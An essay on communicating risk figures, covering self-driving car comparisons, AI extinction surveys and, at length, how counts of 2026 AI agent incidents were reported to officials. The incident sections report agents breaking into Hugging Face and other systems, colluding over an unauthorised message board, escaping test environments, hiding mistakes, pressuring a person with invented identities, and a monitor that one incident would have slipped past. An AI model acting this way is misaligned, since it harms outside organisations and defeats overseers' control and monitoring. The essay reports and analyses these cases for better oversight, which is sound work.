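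The advice is plausible, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Emilie Roth and colleagues, 1990) reports a study in which four diverse groups rated how acceptable they found the guide's 14 examples. Their ratings did not correlate with the guide's predicted order. The study measured acceptability, so it does not show that all comparisons inform people equally well.

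People also seem to want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and estimated that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them as readily, which means 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet this standard, but the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found would not.

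A comparison with the average driver may also fail to persuade people. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found in three studies that people demand extreme safety from self-driving cars partly because they believe they drive better than average themselves. Not all of them can be right, but a careful, sober driver does have a lower risk than an average that includes drunk and distracted people, and could reasonably ask for a stricter benchmark. Waymo has compared its cars in simulations with a model of an unimpaired driver who keeps their eyes on the danger, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

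Requiring self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before allowing them on the road could lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This result depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after the first bad crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

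## Surveys of researchers on human extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so the figures cited for its risk come from asking people how likely they think it is. The best-known figure is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction.

That claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. It put most questions to only a random subset of participants. It asked 162 people how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the 162 answered 10% or more.

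### How the wording changed

In March 2023, Ezra Klein quoted the whole question in his New York Times column *This Changes Everything* and gave the median. Later that month, an essay in the same newspaper by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin reported that over 700 people had taken the survey and that half of them had put the risk at 10% or more. Readers would conclude that about 350 researchers had given that answer, but only about 80 had. The essay kept "disempowerment" in brackets, but Harris and Raskin dropped it in their talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, where they told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct.

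The smaller number of people is a fairly minor problem. AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its participants, so chance alone would shift the "half" by only about 8 percentage points either way. Leaving out "disempowerment" is more serious, because the question also counted a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

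In another question in the survey, AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Again about half of participants (48%) gave it at least 10%, but the median was 5%, and a quarter answered 0%.

The median can be 5% even though 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, because people pick round numbers and hardly anybody gives an answer between 5% and 10%, such as 7%. If another 2 or 3 in every 100 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%.

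### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people and heard back from 2,778.

| What AI might cause | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
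| Extinction or similar disempowerment, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Later papers cite different numbers from these results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and includes the condition that AI first outperforms humans at everything. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the range across all four questions, 37.8% to 51.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the mean of 14.4%. These are all accurate, but someone who had read only one of the papers might think the others were wrong.

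The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is about 15%, and two of the five put the risk at 10% or more. A campaigner could quote the mean, while a sceptic could point out that three of the five researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

The table also gives a higher probability for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route, which is logically impossible because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, and after the 2022 survey AI Impacts suggested that the mismatch might be noise, or that naming a specific cause had made the outcome seem more likely. Noise is now a less convincing explanation, because the gap reappeared in 2023 with far more respondents, and chance would produce a difference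 in means that large less than 1% of the time.

The first row is also odd because its mean was the lowest of the four, even though "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

The trend also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers could share that policy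 view while holding quite different estimates of the risk.

### Who answered

AI Impacts received responses from 17% of the people it contacted for its 2022 survey and 15% for its 2023 survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

Grace thinks selection bias is unlikely to have had much effect. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Her best evidence comes from participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, and their median estimate was also 5%.

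This doesn't rule out subtler bias. People who enjoy speculating about the distant future might be more likely to answer the survey and to take extreme outcomes seriously. Grace found that women and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied less often, but these gaps would bias the results in different directions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, while the group who had studied in Asia gave higher median risks.

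The disagreement among participants is harder to dismiss. In 2023, one in ten put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 25% or more, while over 40% put it below 5%. Grace accepts that when experts disagree this much, most of them must be fairly inaccurate.

### A probability with no frequency behind it

Unlike a 30% chance of rain, a 5% chance of human extinction can't be checked against a set of similar cases, because there is only one humanity. The number describes how strongly someone expects extinction to happen. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts told participants, "Please just give us your current best guesses."

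Converting percentages into counts makes hallucination rates easier to understand, but it only partly helps with these surveys. In "38 in 100 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%", the share of researchers is expressed as a count, but the 10% can't be converted because there is nothing to count.

Even specialists can confuse the two kinds of percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts what share of them would later judge that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected.

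Probabilities for single events can still be useful when forecasters have a track record. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which people made better weather-related decisions, and trusted the forecast more, when given well-calibrated probabilities. "Calibrated" means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. No one can check whether extinction forecasts are calibrated, and a larger survey wouldn't help, because it would only measure more precisely what the typical researcher believes.

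### Percentages and odds

The most striking evidence against taking these numbers literally comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and, by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

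The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the fall. The fall is consistent with experiments in which "1 in X" made risks feel larger, because people who want to express "very unlikely" would then need a bigger X. But that effect was modest. The examples probably caused much of the fall, by giving people a scale on which they could rate extinction as less likely than a newborn becoming president. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the two effects by giving some people percentages with rare examples and others odds with common ones.

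One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that changing the question would affect AI researchers' answers less than the college graduates', because most experts had already formed views. Grace adds that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than other people's. Her first argument is weaker, because the college graduates could also have written 0% or 1%, and their median was still 5% until the question changed.

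The experiment shows that most people don't have a stable number in mind but will give one when asked in either format, so it would also be a mistake to treat 1 in 30 million as the public's "real" belief.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

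*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, although they discussed their reasons for four months and could earn money for persuading others. It is hard to say which group to believe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' skill at predicting the next two years may not extend to the next 75.

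The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026. They are about catastrophe, not extinction, and depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

| Who answered | What AI would have to cause | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
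| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% |

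A headline based on the fourth row, such as "Experts see a 10% risk of AI catastrophe", could easily be mistaken for the old claim about extinction. Sources also define "catastrophe" differently. In the fourth row it means more than 800 million deaths at today's population, whereas IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study from June 2026 in which losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count.

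Personal estimates, often called "p(doom)", are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure depends on that condition, his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's if he expects a slowdown.

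### Soft numbers and vague words

Some critics think that experts have no valid basis for such predictions and that publishing them encourages people to take them too seriously. The history of the 10% claim supports the second criticism. People can easily repeat a percentage without the survey question that produced it, and it looks like a measurement.

Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but gives two reasons to publish them. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worried about extinction, and the surveys disprove this even if every estimate is wrong. Governments also have to decide whether to restrict or promote AI, and any decision relies on a guess about the risk, even if the guess is unstated.

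An estimate given in words is still a guess, and it can mislead people more than a number would. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he could easily have taken as encouragement.

Defining probability words helps only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 0% to 10%. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to volunteers in 24 countries, and found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People read them more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the words. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance of extinction and a 10% chance are both "very unlikely".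 From the same survey answers, an official could therefore hear either that researchers consider extinction very unlikely or that half of them see at least a 10% chance.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Giving a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The result may not carry over to estimates of extinction risk, because unemployment has a true value that statisticians can estimate.

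For a survey of opinions, the useful range to report is the spread of the answers. A confidence interval like the one for Anthropic's blackmail test would reflect only sampling error in the median, and would make the forecast look far more certain than it is. In 2023, the middle half of answers to the general question about extinction or disempowerment spanned 19 percentage points, which is more informative than the median of 5%.

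How much the uncertainty in these estimates matters depends on the decision. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% risk of extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean 30 million, so either could justify expensive precautions. A risk of 1 in 30 million would mean about 270. The disagreement between experts and superforecasters may therefore matter less to a government than whether the format affects researchers' answers as much as it affected the college graduates'.

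## The 2026 agent incidents and their readers in government

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had also entered other organisations' systems. People could count these incidents, unlike human extinction, and the counts available to officials over the next four months ranged from four to tens of thousands.

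| Figure | What was counted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Incidents in which Claude entered outside systems without permission | July to September |
| 6 | OpenAI's new reports of concerning behaviour by its models | 16 September |
| Over 80 | Times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents in testing | 16 November |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the Hugging Face attack | 26 August |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used an unauthorised message board | 26 August |
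| About 17,600 | Actions in the Hugging Face attack | 27 July |
| Tens of thousands | Episodes under review at OpenAI and Anthropic | 26 September |

These figures can be consistent, because a single incident can involve several runs (each one attempt by a model at a task), hundreds of agents and thousands of actions.

### One attack, several counts

The Hugging Face attack accounts for three of the rows. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of these later joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions,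 according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A reporter could therefore accurately describe the same event as one incident, about 700 attackers or about 17,600 actions.

The percentages vary just as much. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the message board. But OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents in these experiments, and if that means 20,000, only 3.5% attacked. Wijk and colleagues also report that 533 agents were active on the board as the attack picked up speed, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Each percentage is correct for the group it describes, but only the 3.5% describes OpenAI's agents in general.

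Even two counts of "actions" may not be comparable. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a thousandth of the Hugging Face figure, but the institute counted acts that broke the rules, while Hugging Face seems to have counted every step it could reconstruct. Although the testers reported no resulting harm, IST considered the British case more concerning than the Hugging Face one because an agent had invented people to pressure a real person.

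### Four, six and more than 80

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three incidents involving six runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. There are more runs than incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four runs of one test.

OpenAI's six reports are much more varied. OpenAI called them "six reports on unexpected or concerning model behavior" in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains what they cover. In one, a model's summaries of its own work included instructions to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another covers uploads to public websites on two occasions, months apart. In a third, models in training tried to hide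 their mistakes. The headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the six reports as six incidents, but a count of individual cases would be much higher.

Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's six are different mixes of incidents, so the counts don't show that the two companies had similar records. All of Anthropic's were break-ins, while most of OpenAI's were not. OpenAI's count also excludes the Hugging Face attack, which it had already disclosed. The companies used different thresholds too. Anthropic reported finding no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been less severe ones. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters, so it will tend to publish more incidents than a company with a higher threshold.

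Reinterpreting incidents can also change a count. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude had disregarded evidence to the contrary and behaved recklessly. Anyone keeping a list of misalignment incidents could have added three in September, although all three had happened by July.

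The figure of 80 comes from the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed to open the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". He also accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, so it is unclear how many were break-ins, how many were failed attempts, and whether the Hugging Face attack counts as one of them or as several.

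The press release gave the number as "at least 80", as Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) noted. In the online summary of Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026), the agents "escaped containment more than 80 times". The difference in number hardly matters. The change from "lost control" to "escaped containment" matters more, because "lost control" could include an agent that never left its test environment but ignored an order to stop. The Loss of Control Observatory uses the phrase even more loosely, for incidents as minor as an agent taking someone's place in a gym class.

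### Tens of thousands of what?

The largest figure, tens of thousands of cases, comes from unnamed sources in an Axios story, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). They said OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating cases in which models took steps that "outside evaluators would consider problematic". The total includes both failed and successful attempts. Some cases come from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the laboratory.

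Mills explained all of this, but the headline called the cases "security incidents", which many readers would take to mean break-ins. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) repeated the phrase and reported that the investigations were fuelling new calls for government action. The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed could all be among the tens of thousands, just as the hundreds of crashes Waymo reports are mostly minor but include a few serious ones.

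Disclosure dates can also mislead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, described the incidents as going "from a trickle to a flood" in September. But Anthropic began its search on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and the incident it added in September had happened in January. The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents was from the previous October. A chart based on disclosure dates would show a surge in September even if agents had misbehaved at a steady rate all year.

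### What to divide by

Anthropic published how many records it searched, so readers can calculate a rate. That rate depends almost entirely on which search they use.

| What Anthropic searched | Size | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (July) | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| A much wider set of transcripts (September) | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

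The second rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, although it includes one more break-in. The wider search covered training, tests unrelated to security and the logs of agents working for other agents. Claude had no reason to attack anybody in most of these cases, so including them makes the rate look reassuring without showing that Claude behaves well when it does have a reason. The first denominator is closer to what a reader needs, but it is incomplete because the July search missed the group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

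A third rate is far higher. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Like the blackmail test, the simulation measured how often a model acts harmfully once it has the opportunity. The rate of 1 in 69 million is so low mostly because the opportunity rarely arose.

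The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* misdescribed the wider search. Anthropic had already found all four incidents before that search, which found the same four and nothing else as serious. Software first screened the transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

Finding all four known cases is good but limited evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also tested some of its newer monitoring tools on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. It is safest to treat four as a minimum count.

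The other figures come with less information about their denominators. Mills's sources said that companies conduct "hundreds of thousands of test runs" or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs adds up to tens of thousands. Her example is Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, 20,000 episodes would require about 1.3 million runs. But the tens of thousands also include incidents in real use, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

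*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations. The volume of data shows how much work the investigation takes, but it can't be used as a count of runs. Counting organisations also differs from counting incidents, because an incident can affect several organisations and the same organisation can be affected more than once.

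### A small chance, repeated

Laboratories run their agents so often that even very rare failures become likely. If each run has a chance *p* of ending in a break-in, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is what happens if *p* is 1 in 100,000:

| Runs | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one |
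|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A laboratory that made its agents ten times safer but ran them ten times as often would still expect the same number of break-ins.

People tend to underestimate this kind of cumulative risk. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. The first gave them a 50% chance of drawing a red marble. The second gave them seven draws from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red, and they would win if they drew at least one red marble. Most people preferred the first bet, although the second had a 52% chance of winning.

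Showing people the cumulative risk can change what they plan to do. For *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the risk of a disabling injury on one car trip was about 1 in 100,000. They told others that the risk over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, was about 1 in 3. Both figures assume the same risk per trip, but 39% of the people given the lifetime risk expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% of those given the risk per trip. An official who hears that agents break out in 1 run in 100,000 likewise has only the risk per run, and would be better informed by the number of break-outs expected in a year.

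The formula assumes that runs are independent, but copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, so a situation that leads one copy to fail will probably lead others to fail too. In the incident with four runs, the test's fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude made the same mistake every time. All four of Anthropic's incidents also happened in tests built by one outside partner, in environments that were accidentally connected to the internet. The seven runs are therefore much weaker evidence about Claude's general failure rate than seven unrelated failures would be. The agents at Hugging Face were even less independent, because they were recruiting one another.

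Suppose a million runs come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and all the runs in a batch either fail together or go well together. If each run's chance of failure is still 1 in 100,000, the expected number of failures is still 10. But the chance of any failure is about 1%, compared with near certainty if the runs failed independently, and any failure would involve 1,000 agents at once. Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. A long record without incidents is therefore less reassuring than it would be if agents failed independently, and a plan designed for ten separate failures would be inadequate if a thousand agents failed simultaneously.

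### How officials read numbers

Few studies have tested how policymakers read statistics, and apparently no published experiment has tested how they read AI incident counts. The closest evidence is about other topics.

Some legislators struggle with the calculation behind cumulative risk. The Royal Statistical Society asked British MPs for the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses, which is one half times one half, or 25%. In 2011, 40% of 97 MPs answered correctly, and about ten years later 52% of 101 did. The second survey also asked how likely somebody who tested positive for a virus was to have it, given only that the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 1,000. Only 16% of the MPs recognised that they couldn't answer without knowing how common the virus was.

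Officials can also be fairly insensitive to the size of a number. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government officials how much they valued programmes that differed in scale and effect. When a programme's impact was 10% greater, the officials valued it only about 3% more. This rose to about 5% if they saw two programmes side by side or saw the cost per person affected. The same may be true of incident counts, though this is only a guess, because the programmes were about benefits and incident counts are about harm. If so, an official might react to 80 incidents much as they would to 160, and a comparison with another company or period might help.

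Political views also affect how officials read data. For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri asked staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department to interpret a table of results. Some were told the table was about whether a skin cream worked, and others were told the same numbers were about whether minimum wages reduced poverty. The staff were less accurate about minimum wages, and their mistakes tended to favour what they already believed. Discussing problems with colleagues seemed to reduce some biases. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues found something similar among 954 Danish local politicians. More evidence made the politicians rely *more* on their prior attitudes. AI regulation now divides politicians too, so more statistics may not bring them closer together.

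There is plenty of sensible advice on presenting numbers to officials, but it rests mostly on research with patients, students and doctors. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (Riera, Latorraca and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies and documents and favoured natural frequencies over percentages and absolute risks over relative ones. It did not assess the quality of the studies, and one of its main sources on number formats, the Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, found no studies of policymakers.

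### What officials acted on

The first official responses were mainly about how serious the Hugging Face attack was, and none of them required knowing how often agents misbehave. By early August, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI for a briefing, IST reported, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena over the same attack, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

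The attorneys general did cite the number of "attacker actions" in their letter, more than 17,000, as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported. This gives some idea of how persistent the agents were, but a reader who took each action for a separate attack would greatly overestimate the number of attacks. The demands in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) include all materials on "any prior incident" in which an OpenAI agent had entered a system without permission. These materials would help show whether the attack was a one-off, as some people at OpenAI believe, according to Mills.

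California's case relies on both severity and frequency. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, which he could try to prove from this one event. He cites the 80 losses of control to argue that the attack was not isolated. If most of the 80 turn out to be minor, that argument weakens, but the one about the attack itself does not. The missing denominator weakens neither argument much, because millions of runs without a break-in would not excuse a company for breaking into other people's computers.

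A denominator matters much more once officials want to know whether a remedy has worked. If OpenAI reported 40 losses of control next year instead of 80, but ran its agents only a quarter as often because it paused training for most of the year, the rate per run would have doubled.

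## Reporting norms for labs, watchdogs and journalists

Statisticians, medical researchers and AI evaluators have written rules that would have prevented many of these misreadings. But no single set covers everyone who publishes AI safety figures, and most of the rules are voluntary.

### Existing rules

Britain has some of the most detailed rules. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires producers of official statistics to announce release dates in advance, prominently explain the limitations of their data, and estimate the error where they can. If they change a method, they must warn users and, where possible, provide a consistent series of older figures. They must also make the size of any correction clear and challenge notable misuse of their numbers. The regulator can withdraw a statistic's accreditation if the producer stops complying.

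The rule on release dates stops producers from waiting for a striking month to publish. The Loss of Control Observatory counted about half as many incidents per day in June 2026 as in late winter. A body that publishes on a fixed date every month has to report falls like that as well as rises.

The latest edition of the Code also covers public bodies' press releases, speeches and social media posts, which must not cherry-pick figures or place "undue certainty" on them. Companies and charities can adopt the Code's principles and join a public register, but AI laboratories are not required to do so.

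Blastland and colleagues advise anyone who communicates evidence to inform rather than persuade, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence and warn readers about misinformation they are likely to meet. These five rules are good advice, but they don't specify which numbers a press officer should print.

Cochrane's medical reviews use "summary of findings" tables, which show how many people out of, say, 1,000 would have each main outcome with and without the treatment. The tables also give the relative effect with a confidence interval, the number of people studied and a rating of how certain the evidence is. Medical journals in general have been less consistent about giving absolute risks.

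The Science Media Centre's *Communicating statistics and risk responsibly*, a New Zealand guide for journalists, recommends giving absolute risks alongside relative ones. It converts a drug's "25%" reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer into three deaths per 1,000 women over ten years instead of four. The guide then calls this "a reduction of 0.1%" when it means 0.1 percentage points. A professor of statistics had reviewed the guide, so the same mistake by journalists is understandable.

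The closest existing standard for AI is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to report, among other things,

- which threat the test is relevant to, with an example question and answer,
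- how many questions it has and who or what graded the answers,
- the exact model version and the safeguards that were active,
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result,
- how people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison, and
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test could satisfy it if the developer described the test fully. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports on new models often omitted even basic details of method. For example, in its report on o3, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. This probably made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

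### Ten norms

The norms in this table adapt those rules to the problems in the AI cases. "Experiments" means researchers have tested how people respond to that kind of information, mostly in health and apparently never with AI incident counts. "Reasoning" means the norm follows from arithmetic or errors people have made in practice.

| Norm | Who must follow it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the failure and the unit | Whoever counts | Reasoning |
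| 2. Give the numerator and the denominator | Whoever counts, then journalists | Experiments |
| 3. Give absolute figures before relative ones | Press officers and journalists | Experiments |
| 4. Report exposure with every trend, or say it is unknown | Labs and watchdogs | Reasoning |
| 5. Label figures from constructed tests | Labs and headline writers | Mostly reasoning |
| 6. Name the comparator | Whoever makes the comparison | Reasoning |
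| 7. Give a range and say what it leaves out | Whoever counts | Experiments for the range, reasoning for the rest |
| 8. State severity apart from frequency | Watchdogs and journalists | Reasoning |
| 9. Mark changes of method | Whoever counts | Reasoning |
| 10. Publish corrections that explain the old figure | Everyone who published it | Experiments |

Defining the failure and the unit (norm 1) often takes only a sentence. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents "over 80 times" would be much easier to interpret with a definition such as "We count each test run in which an agent acted outside its assigned environment, whether or not it caused harm."

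Giving both the count and the total (Norm 2) lets readers check a rate and calculate a different one. "Claude broke into outside systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs" is better than either "six runs" or "0.004% of runs". Writers who compare two rates should give them the same denominator, which makes the difference easier to work out.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes close to following norm 3. It reports that incidents with a high impact on national security "almost tripled" from 2023 to 2024, then gives the counts, 10 and 29. Putting the counts first would be better: "There were 29 such incidents in 2024, up from 10 in 2023." The evidence for this norm's effect on persuasion is much stronger than the evidence for its effect on understanding.

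MIT's counts still lack an exposure figure (norm 4). The number of companies that have adopted AI is a poor substitute. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

Santoro calls a numerator without a denominator "uninterpretable," which is fair for a trend but too strong for a single well-documented case. If the denominator is unknown, the report should say so, for example, "Nobody knows how many tasks people gave to AI agents in either month."

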